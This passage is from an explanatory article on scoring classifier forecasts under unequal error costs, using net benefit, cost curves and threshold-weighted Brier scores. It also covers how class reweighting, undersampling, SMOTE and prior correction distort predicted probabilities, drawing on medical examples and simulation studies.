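The earlier forecasts for 1,000 patients show the difference. The constant forecast was 2 per cent for everybody, the graded forecasts were 0.5 and 8 per cent, and the inflated forecasts were 10 and 40 per cent.

| Forecasts | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss | Cost to a doctor with a cost ratio of 99 |
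|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 98% | 0.0196 | 0.098 | 980 |
| Graded | 98% | 0.0187 | 0.081 | 580 |
| Inflated | 98% | 0.0464 | 0.202 | 980 |

No forecast reaches one half, so all three sets have the same accuracy. Both proper scores rank the graded forecasts first and the inflated ones last. Compared with the constant forecast, the graded forecasts improve the Brier score by only 5 per cent and log loss by only 17 per cent, but they cut this doctor's costs by 41 per cent.

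### Curves that show each user's cost

The *Murphy diagram*, which Ehm and colleagues named in 2016, shows where such a gain comes from by plotting the average cost-weighted error at every threshold. The area under the curve is half the Brier score. The constant and graded forecasts have the same curve below 0.5 per cent, where both lead to treating everybody, and above 8 per cent, where both lead to treating nobody. All of the gain goes to users with thresholds in between, and the Brier score averages it with zeros from the other 92.5 per cent of the range.

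Drummond and Holte's *cost curve* also allows for a changing base rate. Its horizontal axis is the share of the total possible cost that comes from false negatives:

x = base rate · cFN / (base rate · cFN + (1 − base rate) · cFP)

Here correct decisions cost nothing. With a base rate of 2 per cent and a cost ratio of 99, x is 1.98 / 2.96, or 0.67. The vertical axis is the cost as a share of what it would be if every decision were wrong. A classifier with a fixed cut-off is a straight line from its false positive rate at x = 0 to its false negative rate at x = 1. Treating the 200 patients at 8 per cent gives a height of 0.20 at x = 0.67, against 0.33 for treating everybody. Because x combines cost and base rate, one graph covers many combinations of the two, though Flores and colleagues object in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that a change in x doesn't show which of them has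 changed.

In medicine, the usual graph is the *decision curve*, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006. It plots the *net benefit* of a forecast at each threshold t:

net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) · t / (1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among n patients. The factor t / (1 − t) converts false positives into the units of true positives. At a threshold of 1 per cent it is 1/99, since the doctor would accept 99 needless treatments to catch one case. The graded forecasts lead the doctor to treat 200 patients, 16 of them ill:

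treating the 200: 16/1,000 − (184/1,000) / 99 = 0.0141

treating everyone: 20/1,000 − (980/1,000) / 99 = 0.0101

treating no one: 0

Per 1,000 patients, using the forecasts is worth about as much as finding 14 sick patients with no false alarms, compared with about 10 for treating everyone. A doctor with a threshold of 10 per cent who follows the forecasts treats no one, while treating everyone at that threshold has a net benefit of −0.089.

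*Cite What You Explore* (2026) uses net benefit to compare three models that predict eight diseases, where a positive decision means referring the patient for review. Before recalibration, the models had worse Brier scores than a constant forecast at the base rate. After recalibration on separate data, all three had a higher net benefit at each threshold tested than reviewing every patient. Like the inflated forecasts, the models' original forecasts were badly calibrated but still informative.

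Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024) show in *Weighted Brier Score* that net benefit and the cost-weighted error always rank forecasts in the same order at any single threshold. Their averages over several thresholds can rank forecasts differently, because net benefit fixes the value of a true positive at 1, while the cost-weighted error makes the two error costs add up to 1. Zhu and colleagues also repeat the criticism that each point on a decision curve assumes a single threshold for the whole population. If young cancer patients would accept surgery at a 10 per cent risk of progression and old patients at 20 per cent, no point on the curve describes both groups.

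### AUROC, F1 and the G-mean

Researchers often prefer measures that don't require a cost ratio. The most common in medicine is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half. The constant forecast has an AUROC of 0.5. The graded and inflated forecasts both have an AUROC of 0.81, because they rank the patients in the same order and AUROC depends only on that order. It therefore can't show which of the two is safe to act on.

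AUROC also contains hidden costs. The statistician David Hand showed in 2009 that, for calibrated forecasts, it equals

1 − (average cost-weighted error) / (2 · base rate · (1 − base rate))

where the thresholds in the average come from the model's own forecasts. For the graded forecasts, 80 per cent of the weight falls on a threshold of 0.5 per cent and 20 per cent on a threshold of 8 per cent, simply because those are the shares of patients who get these forecasts. Another model for the same patients would have other weights, though the costs of treating or missing them would be the same.

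*F1* and the *G-mean* judge a set of yes-or-no decisions. F1 combines precision, the share of positive decisions that are right, with recall, the share of events caught:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

G-mean = √(share of events caught × share of non-events correctly left alone)

Treating the 200 patients gives an F1 of 0.145. Treating one more patient, whose probability is p, adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if p exceeds half the current F1. The threshold here is about 7 per cent, which implies a cost ratio of about 13, whatever the real costs are. A model with a higher F1 would imply a different ratio.

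The G-mean of the same decisions is 0.81. When a classifier does about equally well on both classes, the G-mean favours treating patients whose forecast probability is above roughly the base rate, here 2 per cent, so it implies a cost ratio close to the ratio of the class sizes. The G-mean is 0 both for treating everybody and for treating nobody, although the doctor's cost is about twice as high for treating nobody.

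Neither measure assesses calibration. At a fixed cut-off of one half, both are 0 for the graded forecasts, and a resampling method such as SMOTE can raise both just by pushing scores over the cut-off.

### What researchers report

In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to find which measures were reported in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, ICML (general machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health). Among papers with yes-or-no classifiers, 55.8 per cent at ICML and 61.3 per cent at FAccT reported accuracy. At CHIL, 78.8 per cent reported AUROC and 33.6 per cent accuracy. Proper scores such as the Brier score appeared in fewer than 15 per cent of papers, and in fewer than 5 per cent at ICML. People checked only a handful of the model's readings, but they found its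 reports of accuracy and AUROC reliable.

Flores and colleagues argue that the choice of measure should depend on whether each case can be decided separately and whether the threshold is known. A quota can link cases, for example when a hospital has a fixed number of intensive care beds. The quota fixes the number of positive decisions, so the total cost depends only on how many of them are right, and the cost ratio can't change which model is best. Ranking measures such as AUROC make sense there if the size of the quota is uncertain. Most uses, they argue, involve separate decisions and uncertain thresholds, which call for averaging over thresholds rather than using accuracy or AUROC.

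### Which thresholds should count

No real group of users has thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, as such an average assumes. The Brier score gives half its weight to users who mind a false alarm more than a miss, though few doctors do. All the weather users Richardson lists have cost-loss ratios of 0.125 or less, a range that gets an eighth of the weight.

Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, call the weights that common scores give to users with different costs "pathological". Accuracy assumes equal costs, the Brier score assumes nothing about costs, and log loss gives the most weight to users for whom one type of error costs almost nothing, who hardly need a forecast. The term seems too strong for the Brier score when a forecaster knows nothing about the users, though forecasters usually know something about them.

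The choice of weights matters only because real forecasts are imperfect. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities would rank first on every proper score. *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value* (Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull, 2025) points out that two imperfect forecasts can change rank when the score changes. Zhu and colleagues simulate two calibrated models that tie on both AUROC (0.831) and the Brier score but have net benefits of 0.327 and 0.384 at a threshold of 0.3.

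One reply is to average over a plausible range of thresholds only. Flores and colleagues show that this takes little extra work. For thresholds between a and b, the analyst moves every forecast below a up to a and every forecast above b down to b, then computes the Brier score. The analyst does the same with the outcomes themselves, treating them as forecasts of 0 and 1, and subtracts the second score from the first. Dividing by 2(b − a) gives the average cost-weighted error over the range. (The paper's main text omits the 2, but its appendix derives it.)

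With thresholds from 1 to 5 per cent, the graded forecasts of 0.5 and 8 per cent become 1 and 5 per cent. Their average error is 0.0094, compared with 0.0182 for the constant forecast and 0.0294 for the inflated forecasts. The graded forecasts now score 48 per cent lower than the constant one, compared with 5 per cent lower on the ordinary Brier score.

This also answers a criticism by Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, who argued in 2017 that the Brier score doesn't measure clinical value. In their simulation, a highly specific test had a better (lower) Brier score than a highly sensitive one, 0.14 against 0.41, although the sensitive test had the higher net benefit at a threshold of 5 per cent. Flores and colleagues repeated the simulation and averaged over thresholds from 5 to 20 per cent. Their ranking matched the ranking by net benefit at 5 per cent, except for treating everybody, which does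 well at 5 per cent and badly at 20.

A real example concerns tamoxifen, a drug that can prevent breast cancer. Guidelines disagree on whether doctors should offer it when a patient's risk of the disease reaches 1.66, 2 or 3 per cent. One of the four models compared was adjusted during training to a threshold of 2 per cent. A hospital choosing by the ordinary Brier score would have rejected this model, which had by far the worst score (0.0415, against 0.0263 for the others), even though it scored best over the range of thresholds from 1.66 to 3 per cent.

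Zhu and colleagues prefer weights that rise and fall smoothly around a likely threshold. For patients whose typical cost ratio is 7, they use weights that peak at a threshold of 1/8, and they report that a narrow and a wide curve ranked prostate cancer models in the same order. They suggest finding the weights by asking doctors to make treatment decisions for patients with stated risks. Flores and colleagues reply that doctors can name the lowest and highest sensible thresholds more easily than the width of a curve. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies the same family of curves to forecasts of whether an AI agent will succeed at its task, and notes that the score stays proper with any of these curves.

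Evidence that custom weights pick better models is mixed. Schneider and colleagues compared ten classification and ten regression models on five data sets each, and their weighted scores agreed best with the users' results. But those results came from the same kinds of decision that the scores were built to measure. In a more independent test, with a wind farm selling electricity a day ahead, they measured agreement on a scale from −1 (the reverse ranking) to 1 (the same ranking). Median agreement was −0.16 for log loss and 0.16 for both weighted scores, though theirs was negative on some test sets. The weighted scores were therefore still a weak guide to which model would earn the most.

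Shahroudi and colleagues instead train a neural network to find the weights from the results of past decisions. They have tried this only on forecasts of quantities, such as demand. The method suits organisations that can observe what their decisions earned but can't specify the costs.

### When the base rate changes too

A hospital may know its cost ratio but not how common the disease will be where it uses the model. For this situation, *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, by Flores and colleagues, proposes fixing the costs and averaging over base rates. The method assumes that the proportions of sick and healthy patients vary between locations, but the characteristics of each group do not.

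Under that assumption, a change in the base rate multiplies every patient's odds of disease by the same factor. If the base rate rises from 2 to 4 per cent, the odds roughly double, and a forecast of 0.5 per cent becomes 1.02 per cent. A doctor with a threshold of 1 per cent should now treat the 800 patients who went untreated under the graded forecasts. Doubling the odds has the same effect on decisions as halving the threshold odds, so an average over base rates is also an average over thresholds, and a version of log loss can compute it.

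The hospital names the lowest and highest base rates it expects. The method weights the base rates in this range evenly on a log-odds scale, so if the range is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, about half the weight falls below 1 in 1,000. It adjusts the forecasts to each base rate, applies the hospital's cost threshold and averages the net benefit. This average has a simple formula, a log loss with the forecasts cut off at both ends, and is measured in true positives. Poor calibration within the relevant range lowers the score, but errors that could not change a decision do not affect it.

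Flores and colleagues illustrate the approach with predictions of death in intensive care. When they separated sharpness from calibration, the forecasts for African American patients were sharper but badly calibrated, while those for white patients had almost no calibration error. AUROC alone might suggest that the model served African American patients better, because it was noticeably higher for them. Flores and colleagues acknowledge that the public data contain too few African American patients to generalise from. The method also requires a known cost ratio. Averaging over uncertain costs and base rates together is possible, but the resulting formulas are hard to compute and interpret.

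## How reweighting and resampling build costs into training

An engineer who knows the cost ratio before training can build it into the loss or the training data and leave the cut-off at one half. The usual methods are weighting the loss, deleting or copying examples, relabelling them, and creating synthetic ones. In an ideal model, with unlimited data and enough flexibility to represent the true probabilities, weighting, random deletion and copying all shift the outputs by the same known formula.

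### Weighting the loss

Take a large group of patients whose X-rays look the same to the model, and suppose that a share p of them have pneumonia. The model has to give them all the same output, q. If the engineer multiplies the log loss on every sick patient by w, the average loss in the group is

−w · p · ln q − (1 − p) · ln(1 − q)

As q rises, the first term falls at a rate of wp / q and the second grows at a rate of (1 − p) / (1 − q). The loss is lowest where the two rates are equal, which gives

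q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

Without a weight (w = 1), the output is p itself. With a weight of 99 and a true probability of 0.01, wp and 1 − p both equal 0.99, so the output is 0.5. The output rises with a patient's risk, so a threshold of 0.5 on the weighted output gives the same decisions as a threshold of 0.01 on the true probability.

| True probability | Output with a weight of 99 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% |
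| 0.5% | 33% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 2% | 67% |
| 8% | 90% |
| 40% | 98.5% |
| 70% | 99.6% |

The weight spreads the low probabilities, where this doctor's decisions change, further apart and moves the high ones closer together. It keeps the patients in the same order, so AUROC stays the same. The weight multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p), by w.

Autor and colleagues prove that the result holds for any strictly proper loss, so training with the Brier score gives the same outputs. Their version also covers more than two classes. The ideal model multiplies each class's probability by its weight, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

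### Deleting and copying examples

In *random undersampling*, the engineer deletes some of the negatives at random and trains on the remaining data with the ordinary loss. Suppose a hospital has X-rays from 10,000 patients who each had a 1 per cent chance of pneumonia, and 100 were sick and 9,900 healthy. If the engineer keeps every sick patient and one in 99 of the healthy ones, 100 of each remain, so the model learns to output 0.5 for X-rays of this kind, as it would with a weight of 99 on the sick patients.

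Elkan's theorem gives the number of negatives to keep for any threshold. If the learning algorithm cuts its output at p₀ and the costs call for a threshold of p*, the engineer should multiply the number of negatives by

[p* / (1 − p*)] · [(1 − p₀) / p₀]

With p* at 0.01 and p₀ at 0.5, the factor is 1/99, so a collection of 1,000 sick and 99,000 healthy patients shrinks to 1,000 of each. If the algorithm cut its output at 0.2 instead, the factor would be 4/99, and 4,000 healthy patients would remain. Elkan warns against swapping the two thresholds. The engineer trains on the altered data and then cuts at p₀, not p*. The deletion must also leave the mix of cases among the healthy patients unchanged, which it would not do if the engineer deleted mainly those with clear X-rays.

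The base rate doesn't appear in the theorem. If the hospital had 1,000 sick patients and only 4,000 healthy ones, it would keep about 40 of the healthy patients at the same costs, leaving 25 sick patients for every healthy one.

*Random oversampling* copies positives instead. If every sick patient appears 99 times in the data, the total loss is the same as with a weight of 99. In practice, engineers usually draw the copies at random, so some patients appear more often than others, and many combine copying with deletion. *SMOTE* (Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues, 2002) describes a study of radar images by Solberg and Solberg that had 42 oil slicks and 2,471 look-alikes. The Solbergs drew 100 examples of each, repeating some slicks, and trained a decision tree that misclassified 14 per cent of the slicks and 4 per cent of the look-alikes. Their sampling was equivalent to a weight of about 59 on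 the slicks, which is right if missing a slick costs 59 times as much as a false alarm.

Repeated examples can lead a model to memorise them. Ling and Sheng report that Zadrozny, Langford and Abe found this problem in 2003 and proposed a form of cost-proportionate sampling that avoids copies. The method considers each training example once and accepts it with a probability of

cost of an error on this example / Z

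where Z is at least as large as the highest cost. With costs of 99 and 1 and Z set to 99, this keeps all the sick patients and about one in 99 of the healthy ones. The same rule works when costs differ within a class. If missing a 1,000-dollar fraud costs ten times as much as missing a 100-dollar fraud, the larger one is ten times as likely to enter the sample. Since a single sample leaves out most of the data, the full method, called Costing, draws several samples, trains a classifier on each and combines their answers.

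### Relabelling the data

MetaCost, which Pedro Domingos introduced in 1999, changes the diagnoses in the training data but keeps the number of examples the same. It first trains many decision trees on random samples of the data and averages their predictions to estimate each patient's probability of disease. It then compares each estimate with the cost threshold and replaces the patient's diagnosis with the decision that has the lower expected cost. Finally, it trains one ordinary classifier on the new labels.

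Suppose the averaged trees produce the graded forecasts from the earlier example, 0.5 per cent for 800 patients and 8 per cent for 200. With a threshold of 1 per cent, MetaCost labels all 200 as "treat", including the 184 who are healthy. It labels the other 800 as "do not treat", including 4 who are sick. The final classifier learns to tell these two groups apart.

MetaCost first uses the costs to make decisions, then trains a second model to imitate those decisions. According to Waikato's *Metacost*, a documentation page for the Weka machine learning software, the results should resemble those from applying the costs directly to the averaged forecasts. The user ends up with a single classifier, which is fast and, if it is a small tree, readable. But its output shows only whether a forecast was above the threshold, so nobody can convert it back into a probability of disease.

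### Creating synthetic examples

Chawla and colleagues developed SMOTE because copying positives works badly with decision trees. A tree divides the data into boxes, and when the same positive appears many times, the tree tends to put a small box around it that new positives won't fall into. They compared the two methods on mammogram data with 260 calcifications, which can be a sign of cancer, and 10,923 other examples. At high rates of oversampling, the trees trained on copies were much larger than those trained with SMOTE and recognised fewer of the calcifications.

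For each positive xᵢ, SMOTE finds the five most similar positives, picks one of them, xⱼ, at random and creates a new example between the two:

x_new = xᵢ + λ(xⱼ − xᵢ)

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Chawla and colleagues illustrate this with a positive at (6, 4) and a neighbour at (4, 3). If λ is 0.5, the new example is at (5, 3.5). To triple the number of positives, the method creates two new ones from each original, using two different neighbours. (The published pseudo-code doesn't quite match this description. It draws a separate λ for each feature, which can put the new example anywhere in the rectangle between the two points.)

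In the original experiments, the researchers also deleted negatives at random. On the mammogram data, combining the two methods gave an AUROC of 0.933 at the best setting, compared with 0.926 for deletion alone. The method became very popular, and Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, count 34,416 works that cite the original paper. They break the rule down into six choices, such as which positives to start from and where to place the new example, and find that each of the 37 variants they examined changes at least one of them.

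### Recovering the true probability

An engineer who knows the weight can undo its effect. Solving the earlier formula for p gives

p = q / (q + w(1 − q))

After undersampling, w is 1 divided by the share of negatives kept. Suppose the bank in Matloff's card example keeps all 492 frauds and 1 per cent of the honest payments, which is about 2,843. The share of fraud in the training data rises from 0.17 to 15 per cent. If the model outputs 0.5 for a payment, the true probability of fraud is 0.5 / (0.5 + 100 × 0.5), or just under 1 per cent. An output of 0.9 corresponds to about 8 per cent. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues analyse this distortion mathematically and in experiments in *Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification* (2015).

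In statistics, this adjustment goes by the name of *prior correction*. It is especially simple in logistic regression, where the model adds up an intercept and a contribution from each feature to get the logarithm of the odds. Multiplying the odds by w adds ln w to this sum, so sampling changes only the intercept. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, give the amount to subtract from the intercept as

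ln [ ((1 − τ) / τ) · (ȳ / (1 − ȳ)) ]

where τ is the share of events in the population and ȳ their share in the sample.

King and Zeng's data on wars between countries has 303,814 observations, each a pair of countries in a given year, of which 1,042 were at war. If a researcher keeps all the wars and twice as many peaceful pairs, the amount to subtract from the model's intercept is ln 145, or 4.98. After this correction, a pair to which the model had given a 60 per cent chance of war has a chance of about 1 per cent.

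King and Zeng's aim was to save work, not to account for error costs. A researcher who adds a new variable has to look it up for every pair of countries, and most pairs, such as Burkina Faso and St Lucia, add almost no information because they have so little to do with each other. They estimate that sampling can save up to 99 per cent of the variable costs of data collection, and they seldom see a reason to collect more than two to five times as many peaceful pairs as wars. The correction for this sampling predates their work, and epidemiologists usually credit it to Prentice and Pyke (1979), econometricians to Manski and Lerman (1977).

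In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker address the same problem for classifiers in general, when class shares in the training data differ from those in the real world. With several classes, the correction multiplies each output by that class's true share divided by its share in the training data, then rescales the outputs to add up to 1.

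Online advertisers use undersampling to speed up training, randomly discarding most of the cases in which a user did not click. Johannes Haupt notes in a blog post that thousands of users may ignore an advertisement for each one who clicks on it. Without a correction, a model trained on the remaining data overestimates the chance of a click. This matters if an advertiser bids the value of a click multiplied by its probability. Suppose a click is worth 2 euros, its true probability is 0.1 per cent and the engineer keeps 1 per cent of the non-clicks. The uncorrected model gives a probability of 9 per cent, so the advertiser bids 18 cents to show an advertisement when the showing is worth 0.2 cents.

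An engineer who doesn't know how someone else sampled the data can't use the formula, but recalibrating on held-out data with the natural base rate may still work. A common method, Platt's scaling, fits a logistic regression that predicts the outcome from the model's output. *Using Platt's Scaling for Calibration After Undersampling* examines its limitations. Under the formula above, undersampling shifts the log-odds by a constant, so a logistic regression can reverse it exactly if its input is the log-odds of the model's output, but fitting it to the output itself gives a curve of the wrong shape.

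### Learners that rebalancing barely changes

Elkan proved a rule for rebalancing training data but advised against rebalancing with two common kinds of learner. The first is the Bayesian classifier, which models the sick and healthy patients separately. It estimates how often each feature occurs in each group and combines these estimates with the base rate to get a probability. Deleting healthy patients at random doesn't change what healthy patients look like on average, so it changes only the base rate. The engineer could have got the same result by moving the threshold, without losing any data.

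The simplest classifier of this type, *naive Bayes*, assumes that features are independent within each class, so its probabilities are usually too close to 0 or 1. It still tends to rank cases well. Elkan therefore recommends testing different thresholds on data to find the one that corresponds to the cost threshold. Rebalancing the training data and using a threshold of one half would not correct the distorted probabilities.

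A decision-tree algorithm chooses each split by measuring how mixed the resulting branches are, and the class shares can affect this measure. One measure multiplies the number of sick patients by the number of healthy ones in each branch, takes the square root and adds up the results. If the engineer keeps one in 99 of the healthy patients, every term shrinks by a factor of √99, so the best split stays the same. The more common measures do depend on class shares, but Elkan argues that the effect is usually small because all the measures have similar shapes.

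A small example shows how the effect can matter. Among 100 sick and 900 healthy patients, a tree can make one of two splits.

| | Branch 1 | Branch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Split A** | 50 sick, 0 healthy | 50 sick, 900 healthy |
| **Split B** | 0 sick, 500 healthy | 100 sick, 400 healthy |

The Gini index, a common measure, is the chance that two patients drawn at random from the same branch have different diagnoses. Averaged over the branches, it is 0.09 for split A and 0.16 for split B, so the tree chooses A. With a weight of 99 on sick patients, the values become 0.14 and 0.07, and the tree chooses B. (The square-root measure prefers B either way.)

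If the tree stops there, split B is much better for a doctor with a threshold of 1 per cent. Split A leaves both branches above the threshold, so the doctor treats everybody, 900 of them needlessly. Split B identifies 500 patients who can safely go home, which reduces the needless treatments to 400. But a tree that keeps growing can make the other split later, and then the order hardly matters, so Elkan's argument is more convincing for large trees than for small ones.

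Elkan acknowledges that class shares strongly affect pruning, the step in which an algorithm cuts back branches that seem unhelpful. When one class is rare, the C4.5 algorithm often prunes the whole tree down to a single leaf that predicts "no". Elkan proposes leaving the tree unpruned and smoothing the share of positives at each leaf. The usual formula is (k + 1) / (n + 2) for a leaf with k positives among n cases. This is quite cautious when the threshold is 1 per cent, because the doctor would treat everyone in a leaf with no sick patients unless it held at least 99 healthy ones.

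An experiment by Chawla and colleagues, however, favored resampling over changing the threshold. On a data set of speech sounds, they compared trees trained after SMOTE and undersampling with a C4.5 tree trained on the original data and used at 17 different thresholds. The trees trained on resampled data had the better trade-off between hits and false alarms over the whole range. But this was only one data set, and they applied the thresholds to the raw class shares at the leaves, while Elkan recommends smoothed ones.

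### Where the equivalence breaks down

With limited data, the methods differ in how much information they use. In the collection of 1,000 sick and 99,000 healthy patients, undersampling with a factor of 1/99 leaves only 2,000 patients to learn from. Weighting keeps all 100,000, but a few sick patients then dominate the loss, so chance features of their X-rays have a large influence. A rough measure from survey statistics divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. By this measure, the weighted data are about as informative as 3,960 patients with equal weights. *When Is Undersampling Effective in Unbalanced Classification Tasks?* (2015), also by Dal Pozzolo's group, finds that the effect of undersampling depends on the sample size, the degree of imbalance, how much the classifier varies between samples and the probability of each case. Because the effect varies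 with this probability, undersampling can help with some patients and harm the forecasts for others.

Unweighted training has a small-sample problem of its own. King and Zeng show that ordinary logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of rare events. In a simplified case with one feature, the error in the intercept is roughly

(π̄ − 0.5) / (n · π̄ · (1 − π̄))

where n is the number of cases and π̄ the average probability. With 1,000 patients and 10 expected events, this makes the odds about 5 per cent too low. With as many cases as Matloff's card data, the error would be about 0.1 per cent, although fraud is much rarer there. For rare events, the size of the error depends almost entirely on the number of events, and King and Zeng provide a correction for it that doesn't require resampling.

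*Regularisation* also affects the two methods differently. Engineers often add a penalty for large coefficients to the loss so that the model fits less noise. If the software sums the losses of all the examples, the total weight is 198,000 in the weighted collection and 2,000 in the undersampled one. The same penalty therefore counts 99 times as heavily after undersampling, and the engineer has to choose its strength separately for each method. In neural networks, large example weights also change the size of the training steps. Autor and colleagues rescaled their weights to prevent this from distorting their comparison.

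The methods also differ when a model is misspecified, meaning that its form can't represent the true probabilities. As an alternative to prior correction, King and Zeng describe weighting the sampled cases during training so that each class counts in proportion to its share of the population. Prior correction is slightly more precise if the model's form is right. When the form is wrong, the best fit depends on which cases count most, so the two methods give different coefficients, and weighting can do better in large samples. SAS, the statistical software company, also tells users that the two corrections aren't equivalent and that weighting seems to work better with a misspecified model.

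SMOTE differs from the other resampling methods even for an ideal model, because it changes the distribution of the positives' features as well as the number of positives. Each synthetic example lies between two real positives, so SMOTE never adds cases beyond the edge of the known positives. If the two were independent random draws, the synthetic examples would have the same average as the real ones but only two-thirds of their variance. SMOTE instead pairs close neighbours, which changes that fraction. Intharah and colleagues cite proofs that the synthetic examples don't generally follow the distribution of the real positives, and that the gap depends on the number of positives, features and neighbours.

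Suppose a disease occurs in patients with very low or very high values of some blood marker, and only three patients in the data have the low-value form. Each of the three has only two others like it, so the rest of its five nearest positives are patients with the high-value form. About 60 per cent of the synthetic patients that SMOTE creates from these three will lie between the two forms, and many of them will have normal values, at which nobody is actually sick. The model will therefore overestimate risk more for people with normal values than for others. No single weight describes this distortion, so the formula for recovering p doesn't work after SMOTE.

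### Counting the costs twice

A weight and a threshold can each account for the full cost ratio, so using both counts the costs twice. Suppose a hospital trains a model with a weight of 99 because a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm. A doctor who knows the same cost ratio then treats every patient whose output is above 1 per cent. An output of 1 per cent from this model corresponds to a true probability of about 0.01 per cent, so the doctor is acting as if a miss cost 99 × 99, or 9,801, times as much as a false alarm. For the 1,000 patients with graded forecasts, the weighted outputs are 33 and 90 per cent, so the doctor treats everybody, at a cost of 980 instead of 580.

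This is easy to overlook when the engineer chose the weight for a different reason, such as correcting for class imbalance. If 2 per cent of patients are sick, giving the two classes equal total weight means weighting each sick patient 49 times as heavily as each healthy one. If the doctor then applies the 1 per cent threshold, which corresponds to a cost ratio of 99, the combined cost ratio is 49 × 99, or 4,851.

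The doctor can avoid the mistake by converting the outputs back to true probabilities, or by converting the threshold to the model's scale. With a weight of 49, a true probability of 1 per cent becomes an output of 33 per cent. The graded patients get outputs of 20 and 81 per cent from this model, so a cut at 33 per cent again selects the right 200. A doctor who doesn't know how the engineer trained the model can compare its average output with the base rate. Here the outputs average 32 per cent in a population where 2 per cent are sick.

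## What resampling does to probabilities in practice

For an ideal model, balancing the classes multiplies every patient's odds by a known number and doesn't change how patients rank by predicted risk. Real models learn from limited data, so resampling might distort their forecasts further, or it might help them recognise the rare class. Since 2022, several research groups have trained the same models with and without resampling and compared the results on new patients.

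### Logistic regression

Much of the debate goes back to simulations by van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*. They generated patients with known true risks in 24 scenarios, with 3 to 24 predictors, 2,500 or 5,000 training cases and a base rate of 1, 10 or 30 per cent. They ran each scenario 2,000 times with fresh data. Each time, they trained logistic regression on the original data and on versions balanced by random undersampling, random oversampling or SMOTE, then tested the models on 100,000 patients with the natural base rate.

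Their main measure was the *calibration intercept*, the constant that, when added to all of a model's log-odds, makes its average forecast match the observed share of events. It is 0 if the average forecast is right and negative if the model overestimates risk. Models trained on the original data had median intercepts between −0.05 and 0.03. After resampling, the intercepts were close to the value that the formula for an ideal model gives, which is the negative of the logarithm of the number of healthy patients per sick patient.

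| Base rate | Median intercept after resampling | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.5 or lower | −ln 99 = −4.6 |
| 10% | −2.1 or lower | −ln 9 = −2.2 |
| 30% | −0.7 or lower | −ln (7/3) = −0.8 |

An intercept of −4.5 means the model's odds are 90 times too high, so a patient with a true risk of 1 per cent gets a forecast of 48 per cent.

Resampling didn't improve the ranking of patients. The median AUROC was never higher after resampling than without it, and after undersampling it was often lower, especially when events were few. With 2,500 patients and a base rate of 1 per cent, undersampling leaves about 25 sick and 25 healthy patients, too few for ordinary logistic regression to fit 24 predictors at all. However, the simulated outcomes came from a logistic formula, so the model already had the right form and there was little for resampling to improve.

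The same researchers used records of 3,369 premenopausal women with tumours in or near the ovaries, 20 per cent of them malignant. The models predicted malignancy from the woman's age, the size of the tumour and the number of small growths on it. Every version had an AUROC of about 0.79 or 0.80. Intercepts were close to 0 on the original data and between −1.32 and −1.50 after resampling; the formula gives −1.44.

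With a cut-off of 50 per cent, the standard model trained on the original data caught only 31 per cent of the cancers and cleared 96 per cent of the benign tumours. The resampled models caught 69 to 75 per cent and cleared 74 to 78 per cent. Lowering the original model's cut-off to 19 per cent, the base rate in its training data, gave results in the same range without resampling.

Doctors who take the resampled models' forecasts at face value will refer too many women for surgery. At thresholds of 30 per cent or more, these models had a negative net benefit, so using them was worse than referring nobody. According to the formula, a forecast of 30 per cent from these models corresponds to a true risk of only about 9 per cent.

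### Machine learning models in simulation

Researchers often use resampling with models more flexible than logistic regression. *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared six learning algorithms, each trained on the original data and on data resampled in four different ways. The study simulated 18 scenarios, 2,000 times each, with 8 or 16 predictors and a base rate of 2, 20 or 50 per cent. Sick patients had higher average values on every predictor and varied less than healthy ones, a pattern that plain logistic regression can't represent exactly.

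At a base rate of 20 per cent, almost every form of resampling made the models overestimate risk. RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble, which undersample the data internally, overestimated risk even when the researchers did no resampling themselves. Their median intercepts were about −1.3, close to the −1.4 that the formula gives for balanced classes.

The effect on ranking depended on the algorithm. The table shows the median AUROC at a base rate of 2 per cent, with 8 predictors and about 1,800 training patients, of whom about 36 were sick. A support vector machine fits the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. A random forest averages many decision trees, while XGBoost adds small trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

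| | Original data | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Support vector machine | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

Undersampling greatly improved the support vector machine's AUROC and somewhat improved the random forest's. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so moving the threshold can't explain these gains. But no resampled model ranked patients better than logistic regression trained on the original data, so a hospital could have got the same benefit by choosing that simpler algorithm. Carriero and colleagues tuned the support vector machine and XGBoost less thoroughly than the random forest, though they doubt that more tuning would change the effect of resampling.

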